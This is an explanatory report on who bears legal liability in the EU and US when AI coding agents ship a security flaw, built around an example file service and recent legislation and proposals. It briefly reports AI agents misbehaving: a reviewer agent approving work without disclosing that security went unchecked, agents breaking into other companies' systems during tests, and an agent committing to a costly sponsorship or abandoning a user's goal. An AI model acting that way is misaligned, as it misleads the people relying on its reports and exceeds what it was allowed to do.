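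A serious objection to rules that require human approval is that the approver may not have time to review every change. If the pipeline produces 60 changes a day and a careful review of each takes 20 minutes, the employee who approves them would need 20 hours a day. In practice, the employee reads "Approved" from the reviewer and "all tests pass" from the tester, and accepts the change. When the file service leaks data, the only person named in the record is an employee who didn't carefully review the change.

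The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

Defenders of human approval can reply that someone has to be able to stop a release, and that an agent can't be held accountable for its decision. This argument is convincing for the Linux kernel, where contributors choose what to submit and can hold back code they don't understand. It is much weaker when an employee has to approve 60 changes by the end of the day.

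A better approach is to change what approval involves. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues that organisations should assign responsibility only where control exists. She distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the change still goes ahead, from an effective gate, where a rejection stops or alters the next step. She also notes that a reviewer can appear ineffective because the interface hid the evidence needed to judge the change.

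For the file service, the approver would need to see the original request, the plan, the security requirements and the list of attacks the tester tried, not just the two favourable verdicts. The approver would also need enough time to read them and the authority to delay the release. The company could give approvers more time for each change by reserving human approval for those that handle outside input, passwords or customer data. It would then need an automatic rule to identify those changes, and the rule might miss a small change to a setting.

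The company can test whether this control works by submitting a version of the file service without the path check, then seeing whether the approver notices and whether a rejection keeps that version out of the release. A gate on the delivery platform, like the one Kainan and Hershman propose, could enforce the rejection. If the approver has neither the time to find the flaw nor the power to stop the release, the manager who set the workload and the deadline has more control over the outcome than the approver does.

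## Liability for defective software in European law

A customer can claim compensation under European product liability law without showing that anyone was careless, though the approver's workload may matter inside the company. The customer has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and removes doubt about whether this no-fault liability covers software. Computer programs and AI systems now count as products, whether people install them or use them over the internet.

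The new rules apply to products that companies first supply in the EU from 9 December 2026. The directive originally said "after 9 December", but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December". Products supplied earlier stay under the 1985 directive. The coder of the file service made its commit on 4 May 2026, so a release that spring would fall under the old rules. Suppose instead that the company releases the service in January 2027.

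### Losses that count

A leak alone, like the one in the file service, gives nobody a claim under the directive. Only natural persons can claim, and only for three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for work

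Financial losses count only if they result from one of these, such as income lost through an injury. If the stranger published a report that led a business customer to lose a contract, the customer would need another legal basis for a claim, such as its contract with the company or national negligence law. People whose personal data leaked could still claim under EU data protection law, which the directive leaves unchanged. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), companies that sell AI agents under their own brand are likewise liable without fault for harm to people but not for financial losses.

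Liability covers property used for both work and private life, such as a laptop, but not files or other data used for both.

The example therefore needs a worse outcome. Suppose private customers store household documents with the service. The stranger reads the configuration file, finds the key to the database that holds them, and deletes the documents. One customer spends €400 replacing lost records and can claim that sum. A customer with a free backup has no material loss. An architect who kept work drawings in the same account can't claim for the drawings.

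### Missing security as a defect

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. What the public may expect depends partly on foreseeable use and any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. According to the directive's preamble, a vulnerability can be enough to make a product defective. A service that gives any stranger the key to its customers' documents would very probably be defective, even though it passed all its functional tests. A notice that AI had written the code and might have made mistakes wouldn't change that, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

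A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what this company or its agents knew. MITRE's public catalogue describes path traversal in detail, so the defence would fail here. It might succeed for a weakness that no researcher had yet found in an encryption method.

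A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that arises after release, but for software it remains liable for defects in anything still under its control, including updates. The company can change its hosted service at any time, so it is liable if a coding agent removes the path check in a later update. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to provide updates, but a manufacturer that fails to supply a necessary security update can be liable for the resulting damage. Publishing a fix doesn't in itself prove that the earlier version was defective, so the company has no reason to delay one on that account.

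### Who counts as a manufacturer

A manufacturer is anyone who develops or produces a product, has it designed or produced by others, or markets it under their own name. If the company bought the finished file service from a vendor and sold it under its own brand, both the company and the vendor would be manufacturers. The employee who approved the release would normally not be a manufacturer, because the company develops and supplies the service.

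The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective and the product's manufacturer had integrated it or agreed to its use. A component is anything built into the product or connected with it, including an online service that the product needs to work. The manufacturer of the whole product remains liable as well.

A firm that substantially modifies someone else's product and then supplies it also becomes a manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard or changes or increases an existing one. If a reseller took a file service meant for one office's internal network and offered it to the public over the internet, the change would probably meet both conditions.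 The reseller could avoid liability by proving that the damage came from a part its change didn't affect. It would argue that it never touched the path code, and the customer would reply that the code became dangerous only because the reseller put the service on the public internet.

If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the customer can also claim against its importer or authorised representative in the EU. This may matter for pipelines that depend on American or Chinese models.

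Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. If the coder had used a volunteer's library with a faulty path check, the company, not the volunteer, would be liable for the damage. Software supplied in exchange for personal data usually loses the exemption, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

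### Three firms and one missing check

Three firms were involved in the file service: the provider of the model behind all four agents, the maker of the agent framework, and the company that shipped the service. The company that shipped it is liable regardless of how the flaw arose. The other two firms' liability depends on whether anything they made became part of the service.

| Source of the flaw | Company | Framework maker | Model provider |
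|---|---|---|---|
| The coder writes the vulnerable line | Liable | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| The framework adds its own faulty file-handling module to the service | Liable | Liable as component maker | Probably not liable |
| The released service uses the model to choose which file to open, and a defect in the model exposes the wrong one | Liable | Probably not liable | Liable as component maker |
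| The coder adds a volunteer's faulty library | Liable | Uncertain | Uncertain |

In the first row, which is the original example, neither the model nor the framework is a component, because the released service runs without them. They are more like the machine tools in a factory than the parts of a car. The customer could still argue that the model or the framework is itself a defective product, and that its defect led to the deleted documents. The directive treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, and it does not require the injured person to have used the defective product.

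There are good arguments against such a claim. The preamble excludes the "mere source code of software" from the definition of a product, and the coder delivered source code. The customer would also have to show that the tool was less safe than the public may expect, and one missing check is weak evidence of that. In the second study by Bai and colleagues, 2.6% of the valid runs by much newer models ended in a silent flaw, so an occasional flaw is probably normal for a coding agent. A tool that left out path checks in most runs would be easier to call defective. The new rules have yet to take effect, so no court has decided the question under them.

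The model provider may have told its customers to review all generated code. This instruction could matter in a dispute with the company, but no contract can limit liability towards the injured person.

### Proving the claim

The evidence rules are meant to reduce the disadvantage of claimants who can't see how a manufacturer made its product. The procedure has four steps:

1. The customer presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. A security researcher's report on the flaw and proof of the lost documents might be enough.
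2. At the customer's request, the court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence that it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document.
3. The customer tries to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link to the standard that national law requires.
4. If the proof of the defect or the causal link falls short, the customer can rely on a presumption, which the company may rebut.

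| What the court finds | What it then presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | The defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The defect |
| The product is defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The causal link |
| Proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

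In the file service, the defect is easy to prove because an expert can send the stranger's request to a copy of the service. Causation is harder to prove because a path traversal flaw that only reads files typically exposes data rather than deleting it. The company could therefore dispute the fourth presumption. The customer might then need the fifth, which requires showing only that the flaw is a likely cause of the deletion.

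Whether proof is "excessively difficult" depends on the case. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works or prove the difficulty itself. But using agents to write the code wouldn't necessarily make proof difficult in this case, because the dispute is about what happened to the database, and an ordinary access log might settle it.

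### A missing or partial agent log

The duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If the company never recorded its agents' sessions, it has no log to disclose, and the first presumption probably doesn't apply. If it has a log and withholds it against a court order, the court should presume that the service was defective. National law determines any further penalty, which may matter if the company deleted the log after the customer complained.

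If the company discloses only part of the log, the parties may dispute whether the rest is relevant. Suppose it discloses the code and the coder's session but withholds the reviewer's instructions. The customer could call this a failure to disclose. The company could answer that liability doesn't depend on fault, so it doesn't matter whether anyone told the reviewer to check security. That answer seems reasonable in this claim, but not in a negligence claim, where the instructions could be central.

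A missing log may hurt the company more than the customer. If another firm removed the path check after the release, the company has to prove that the check was probably there at release. A signed record linking the released package to its commit would help. Without a log, the company would also find it harder to recover its costs from the framework maker.

The time limits help a company decide how long to keep such records. A claimant has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the liable firm. The right to compensation generally ends ten years after the product first reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A company that deletes its traces after a year may therefore lack them for most of the period in which it can face a claim.

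The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) objected to the disclosure rules in its response to the government's bill. *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) argues that the rules conflict with basic principles of German civil procedure. It also warns that companies will have to prepare extensive documentation to guard against claimants who are searching for evidence without a solid case. The plausibility requirement and the limits on disclosure partly address this objection, but the documentation burden is real, since even a small pipeline can produce thousands of session logs.

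How much work a court's order for evidence creates may depend on the country. An August 2026 update to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) compares the national bills. Denmark's bill lets courts order a party to compile existing information into new documents, such as a timeline of what each agent did. Finland's bill lets courts decide how a party presents existing evidence, but does not let them order new material.

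### The hacker and claims between the firms

The company can't reduce its liability by blaming the stranger who deleted the documents, because a manufacturer remains fully liable to the injured person when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The preamble specifically mentions third parties who exploit a vulnerability. A customer's own negligence, such as ignoring a security update, can reduce the claim, but customers can't install updates on a service that the company hosts.

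If several firms are liable for the same damage, the customer can claim the whole sum from any of them. Suppose the flaw came from the framework's own module, and 1,000 customers each lost €400. They could recover the full €400,000 from the company, which could then seek a contribution from the framework maker. National law governs how the firms divide the cost. The directive contains no formula for this, so a Shapley value from re-running the pipeline might serve as evidence but wouldn't bind a court.

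The framework maker would have a defence if the defect came from the company's design or instructions, such as an instruction to leave out the path check. A small software firm can also agree in advance that the manufacturer using its component won't seek repayment. According to Freeman and colleagues, the German and Slovak bills left out this rule, and the German government considered it unnecessary because contract law already allows such agreements.

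This right to repayment applies only between firms that are liable under the directive. If the model provider isn't one of them, the company has to rely on its contract with the provider or on other national law. Whether the contract includes terms on insecure code then matters a great deal.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states have to pass by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by a law firm, gives the position about four months before the deadline:

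| Position | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps only | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the law in October, and the law applies from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's consultation ended on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Other countries may have adopted laws since August.

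In a country that misses the deadline, a customer generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Courts there must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

Some differences will remain even after every country has implemented the directive. Finland's bill doesn't allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, so a company could be liable for the unknown encryption weakness there but not in Germany. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden use milder wording than "excessive difficulties", which may help claimants rely on that presumption. Courts may have to decide whether the directive permits the milder wording.

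### Reporting and logging duties

Two other EU laws regulate software before anyone claims damages. The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products, including apps, and its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). The Act's main requirements for designing secure products and handling vulnerabilities take effect in December 2027.

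A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) adds that a final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. For a severe security incident, the final report is due within one month.

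These deadlines are short for an investigation like the one in the file service, where finding the commit alone could take days. But the company doesn't have to finish tracing the flaw before it reports, because the early warning concerns the exploited flaw, not the agent that caused it.

The Act generally doesn't cover a service that people use only through a browser, but it would cover an app that customers install and the online functions the app needs. An agent framework sold as software is itself a product, so its maker has to report exploited vulnerabilities in the framework. The Act requires technical documentation but doesn't specifically require developers to keep their agents' traces. A breach of its security requirements could still affect a damages claim, since breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume a defect.

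The AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems, such as those that help select job applicants. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed this requirement until December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules.

A pipeline that writes ordinary business software isn't on the list of high-risk uses. If it builds a recruitment system, that system must log its own operation, but the duty doesn't extend to the agents that wrote it. Under the product liability directive, courts can also presume a defect when a product lacks legally required means of logging its operation. Most coding pipelines have no such requirement, so a missing agent trace wouldn't trigger this rule.

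### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

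Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to revive AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal of the rules a big mistake. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to a phone charger whose manufacturer has to pay if it explodes at home. She wants a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI.

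Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules and that Europe needs less regulation. According to Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, took a similar view of the AI Act at a summit in Dublin that month. The division isn't strictly along party lines. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that the centre-right member Axel Voss is among those who see gaps in the law.

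Both sides' arguments are incomplete. The AI Act lets regulators investigate and fine companies, but a fine doesn't compensate the person who was harmed, so the Act only partly meets the demand for liability. The new product liability rules already cover injuries and fires caused by defective software, so the phone charger is not the best example of a gap. Leaks, purely financial losses and harm to businesses are clearer gaps.

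The directive may also not cover harm caused during testing. The debate followed incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems during tests. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it neither supplied the product nor put it into service, which may be true of a model still in testing. The victims were also companies, which can't claim under the directive.

Rules like those of 2022 could help the business customer who lost a contract when the file service leaked its report. The customer would still have to show that the company had been careless, and a log containing no instruction to any agent to check security would be useful evidence.

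## Liability in the United States and proposed rules for agents

The business customer who lost a contract when the file service leaked its report would also have trouble recovering the money in the United States. Most claims over defective software depend on state law, which varies. The customer's main options are claims for negligence, product liability and breach of contract.

### Negligence

In a negligence claim, the customer must show that the company owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a loss. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the state's general rule as making people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care or skill, except to the extent that the injured person was also careless.

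To decide whether a company was careless, courts sometimes weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that testing each release with hostile file names costs $50. Suppose also that 2.6% of releases contain a silent flaw, the test catches 75% of these, attackers exploit one in 20, and the average loss is $400,000. The test then prevents an expected loss of 0.026 × 0.75 × 0.05 × $400,000 = $390 per release, so skipping it would be negligent. But *B* also includes the time developers spend on false alarms. If a reviewing agent caught the same flaws but caused $500 of wasted work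 per release, the formula would excuse the company for not using it. Real courts rarely have such figures, and treat the comparison as a guide.

The company might also argue that it couldn't have foreseen the planner's omission. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses one answer from legal scholarship, which is to judge foreseeability at a more general level. Nobody could predict that the planner would leave out this check in this run, but missing path checks are a well-known type of mistake. Blaming the stranger wouldn't help the company much either, since the check is meant to keep strangers out.

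### The economic loss rule

The business customer's claim will probably fail for another reason. Under the economic loss rule, a person who suffers only financial harm, with no injury or damage to other property, generally can't recover it in negligence or product liability. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), faulty turbines on several ships damaged only themselves. The companies that chartered the ships sued for repair costs and lost income, and the Supreme Court held that they had no product liability claim under maritime law. Many states apply a similar rule outside maritime law.

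Defenders of the rule argue that businesses can deal with financial risks in their contracts, and that without the rule one failure could lead to an almost unlimited number of claims. This argument is reasonable for a customer who negotiated its contract, but less convincing for a supplier whose prices appeared in the leaked report and who never had a contract with the company.

Exceptions vary by state. One is negligent misrepresentation, where a business carelessly gives false information for someone else's guidance and that person justifiably relies on it. If the company had told the customer that outsiders couldn't read its reports, that assurance might support a claim even though the vulnerable code would not.

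### Whether software is a product

American product liability can apply without proof of carelessness, but it is unclear how far it covers software. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, which defines products mainly as tangible property that businesses distribute for use or consumption. Code does not fit this definition easily, but thousands of people may use the same program without being able to inspect it, and the law protects car buyers for the same reason.

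Some courts have begun to accept the comparison. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued over a chatbot that she said had contributed to her son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed the product liability claim to proceed. This early ruling did not decide liability, and the case concerned a consumer app rather than insecure code. The file service is a harder case because the company runs it on its own servers, so it looks more like a service than a product.

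The table applies the three routes to the leaked report and to the earlier variation in which the stranger deletes a private customer's documents.

| Route | What the customer must show | Report leaked, contract lost | Documents deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness caused the loss | Probably blocked by the economic loss rule | Possible if the court treats data as property |
| Product liability | A defective product caused the loss | Probably blocked by the same rule | Possible if the service is a product and data is property |
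| Contract | The company broke a promise | Possible, up to any limit in the contract | Possible, up to any limit in the contract |

### How contracts move the loss

Contract is therefore the business customer's best route, but contracts also determine how much of the loss the company can pass on. Suppose three firms supply the planner, the coder and the reviewer, and the company has to pay its customer $300,000. Three kinds of clause are important:

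- **Disclaimer:** the supplier doesn't promise that the agent's output is correct or secure.
- **Liability cap:** the supplier pays no more than a fixed sum, such as the fees from the previous 12 months.
- **Indemnity:** one party promises to cover certain claims that outsiders bring against the other.

If the planner's supplier has disclaimed all liability, and the coder's and reviewer's suppliers have capped theirs at $24,000 and $6,000, the company can recover at most $30,000. It bears the other $270,000 even if an investigation shows that every mistake was made by a supplier's agent. The customer could try to sue the coder's supplier directly, since a cap in someone else's contract doesn't bind the customer. But if the company had promised to indemnify that supplier, the company would still have to pay.

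In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Delta Air Lines put its losses at more than $500 million, while CrowdStrike argued that its contract with Delta limited its liability to less than $10 million. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue a claim of gross negligence, a serious form of carelessness that can sometimes override a contractual limit. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. The file service's tester made a less obvious mistake, because it ran tests and they passed.

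The Future of Life Institute (2026), which is campaigning for stricter liability, claims that AI developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that have little ability to test or repair the underlying model. Its claim doesn't show how common such clauses are, but the institute is right that customers can rarely repair a hosted model. Customers can still test the code they release, and making them bear part of the loss gives them a reason to do so.

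### California's AB 316

California bars companies from avoiding liability by blaming the agents themselves. Under AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Baker Botts.

The section still lets a defendant present evidence about causation or foreseeability, use any other affirmative defence, and show that another person or company was at fault. The company behind the file service could argue that the documents disappeared because of a disk failure, or that the reviewer's supplier had sold a security reviewer that didn't work. It couldn't defend itself by saying that the coder chose to leave out the check.

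AB 316 doesn't create a new claim, so the customer still has to prove negligence or another basis for liability. It also leaves the economic loss rule in place. Its main effect on a pipeline may be to make records more valuable. Once the company can't blame "the AI" in general, it has to point to a particular person or firm, which requires knowing which agent did what and who supplied it.

A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar defence without a special law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on a chatbot's incorrect answer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about C$800. His loss was purely financial, but he could recover it because the airline had given him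 false information. The ruling doesn't bind American courts, and it concerned a statement to a customer, not a flaw in code.

### The AI LEAD Act

Federal law could change several of these results, but so far Congress has only considered proposals. The most detailed is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue the systems' developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises, or a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. The last claim wouldn't require proof of carelessness.

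The bill would avoid the economic loss rule because its definition of harm includes financial injury. The business customer still might not benefit. The bill defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation, but the section that creates the right to sue lists only individuals, groups of individuals and government lawyers. A court would have to decide whether a company could sue for its own lost contract.

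For the file service, the suppliers of the three agents would be developers, and the company would be a deployer, someone who uses or operates an AI system. A deployer is liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. Writing instructions for a reviewer is normal use, so it would probably count as neither. A deployer can also be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's reach. The company could still face an ordinary negligence claim under state law, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

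The company might itself count as a developer. The definition of an AI system covers software that uses "algorithmic or computational methods" to facilitate actions, and a literal reading could include the file service.

To prove a design defect, the customer would normally have to show that the supplier could have adopted a reasonable alternative design. One such design might be an agent that automatically tests its code with hostile file names before handing it over. The legal blog Drug & Device Law (2025) notes that the bill contains no separate claim for a manufacturing defect, in which a single item falls short of its design. This may matter for coding agents, because if a coder includes the path check in 97 runs out of 100, the other three runs resemble faulty items from a sound production line more than a bad design. The claim for an unreasonably dangerous product might cover them,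 but the courts would have to decide.

The bill would also limit the contracts described above. A developer couldn't enforce a clause that "unreasonably limits liability" for harm the bill covers. The cap of $24,000 on a $300,000 loss might fail this test, although the supplier could argue that the company paid a low price because it accepted the risk.

The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee soon after its introduction, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still lists it as introduced. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

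### Other federal proposals

The Trump administration favours liability over new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks consider existing liability law more effective. Legal experts told Eastland that few precedents settle who pays for harm by agents or how careful developers must be. That is a problem for a policy that relies on lawsuits, because companies can't easily adjust to a standard no court has set.

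Several recent proposals concern agents that attack other systems. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of agents liable for hacking incidents under civil and criminal law. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). The file service's agents left a way in for a human attacker but never attacked anyone themselves, so the bill would do little for the service's customers.

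Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act may be more relevant. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, and Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that it would make suing easier for third parties. If the act covers harm from code that an agent wrote, a customer could sue that agent's supplier without proving that the agent was carelessly designed.

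Other drafts could weaken state laws such as AB 316. A Senate draft from September would create a duty of care for AI firms but override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). An earlier discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, also combines a duty of care with limits on state rules. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) suggests that the act's exceptions may leave substantial room for general state laws. Ordinary negligence law would be more likely to survive such a bill than a rule written for AI.

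### Classifying the harmful step

Some legal scholars think existing doctrines would be sufficient if courts had a better way to apply them to agents. Yao proposes that courts use the log to classify the specific step that caused the harm. Four questions guide the classification:

1. Does the log contain a goal that a person set?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
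3. Did the step fall within the agent's stated abilities and permissions?
4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary, for example by affecting third parties, without anyone's confirmation?

Each class has a counterpart in the law on people who work together. If a person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, the agent resembles an independent contractor. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and the agent agreed to a 24,000-Swiss-franc sponsorship. Because the man had set the goal but not the means, Yao would look first to whoever built or deployed an agent that could make such a commitment unchecked.

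When a person instead follows an agent's advice, the rules on professional advice apply. The person should question the advice, but the developer may be liable if the agent hid how uncertain it was. In the third case, the agent abandons the person's goal. Yao compares this to an employee who leaves work to pursue private business, and would make the developer strictly liable.

The vulnerable line in the file service belongs to the first class. The employee set the goal, and the coder, which had permission to edit the file, wrote the line to achieve it. But Yao places liability on the "developer or deployer", which doesn't settle the dispute between the firms, because the company deployed the pipeline and three other firms developed the agents.

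The same test could apply between agents in a chain, though Yao does not work out how. If the planner only listed two tasks, the coder chose how to do them, so the coder's supplier would be the first candidate for liability. If a detailed plan had specified a function that accepts any file name, the planner's supplier would be a better candidate. The employee relied on the reviewer's advice, "Both tasks are complete. Approved.", which doesn't reveal that nobody checked security. That omission would count against the reviewer's supplier, unless the company had told the reviewer to look only at completeness. If the reviewer had added "Security not checked" and the employee had released the service anyway, much of the fault would have moved to the company.

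Because of this last distinction, suppliers can easily reduce disputes by having a reviewing agent state in every verdict what it examined. The rest of the test is less useful for silent flaws. Its fourth question concerns risky actions taken without confirmation, but the employee approved the release without knowing about the flaw.

Yao also proposes a standard of care for developers that includes keeping tamper-evident logs. If the firm that controls the logging keeps poor records, a court could hold that against the firm or require it to disprove the claim. In a pipeline with three suppliers, each may hold only part of the record. A customer would need to know which firm was supposed to record the messages between the planner and the coder before a court could blame any firm for losing them.

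Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions, and that users may get into the habit of approving every request.

### A graph of people and agents

Mukherjee and Chang focus on the people and firms behind an agent's behaviour. They propose that courts use three observable characteristics of an AI system in place of legal concepts that assume a human mind. Goal-directedness stands in for intent, predictive processing for foresight, and safety architecture for the standard of care. They also propose an Operational Agency Graph, which maps how people, organisations and AI systems influenced one another, so that a court can divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users.

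In their opening example, which resembles a pipeline, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several more agents that copy large amounts of protected material. No agent can be sued, and the user's general request is too remote from the copying to make the user directly liable.

For the file service, the graph would connect the employee, the company and the three suppliers to the agents they instructed or built. The table lists the kind of evidence a court might attach to each agent.

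| Agent | Goal | Evidence of foresight | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Turn the request into tasks | Its model lists path traversal when asked about risks | Its supplier included no step for security requirements |
| Coder | Complete the two tasks | Its model recognises the flaw when asked to review the code | Its supplier included no test with hostile file names |
| Reviewer | Compare the code with the plan | Its model recognises the flaw when asked to look for it | The company told it to check only completeness |

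The last column is the most useful because it links each missing safeguard to a firm that could have added it. In this version, all three suppliers or their customer had a choice, and the company's choice disabled the reviewer.

The other two columns are weaker evidence. All three agents pursued harmless goals, so goal-directedness reveals little about a flaw that nobody wanted. A model that recognises path traversal when asked has the relevant knowledge, but the risk may have played no part in how it wrote the code. A court could reasonably use the result instead to show that the supplier could have prevented the flaw with a simple extra prompt.

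The graph also leaves a court to judge how much each connection counts, even if re-runs of the pipeline supply causal shares.

### Treating the pipeline as one firm

Under another approach, the customer would not have to tell the agents apart. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) compares groups of agents to firms, which the law treats as single entities although many people contribute to their decisions. A customer who buys a faulty car doesn't have to find out which department made the mistake.

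If the pipeline were treated like a firm, the planner, the coder and the reviewer would count as one producer of the file service, whoever supplied them. But a pipeline has no money, registered address or managers who can change how it works, so some person or company would have to be liable for it. The obvious candidate is the company that put the agents together and released their work. The customer would often sue that company first under existing law anyway. This approach would make clear whom the customer should sue, but the division of the loss would still depend on the firms' contracts, including their liability caps and disclaimers. It would also be harder to apply when agents from different owners cooperate briefly and no one has assembled them.

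Joint and several liability is an alternative that doesn't need a fictional firm. The customer could claim the full sum from any liable firm, as under the European rules. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute would authorise this for parties in the value chain of a frontier AI model that caused harm. If it applied to the file service, the customer could still claim the full sum from another liable firm if one supplier was insolvent. But the customer would naturally pursue the richest firm, even if its agent had played a small part, and that firm might raise its prices or stop supplying agents to small companies.

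### A request to the AI companies

More than 100 companies signed a letter calling for stronger cyber defences. In *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security*, Ciaran Martin (2026), the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, replied that AI companies should stop making demands of others in such letters. He argued that their next letter should set out an "operationally and technically realistic framework" for legal accountability for what AI agents do in cyberspace.

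Martin was responding to the break-ins by agents during tests, and he distinguishes between people losing control of agents and malicious hackers using them. The file service fits neither description exactly, because its agents stayed within their tasks and the attacker needed no AI. A framework that covered only agents' own attacks would not change the legal position of the file service's customers.

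The companies are well placed to say what their systems can record and which safeguards they can build. They also have an interest in rules that leave the loss with their customers, so legislators shouldn't adopt their proposal without changes. Legislators could test whether it settles the practical questions in a case with several suppliers: who keeps the messages that pass between their agents, for how long, and who pays the customer while the firms argue about the rest.
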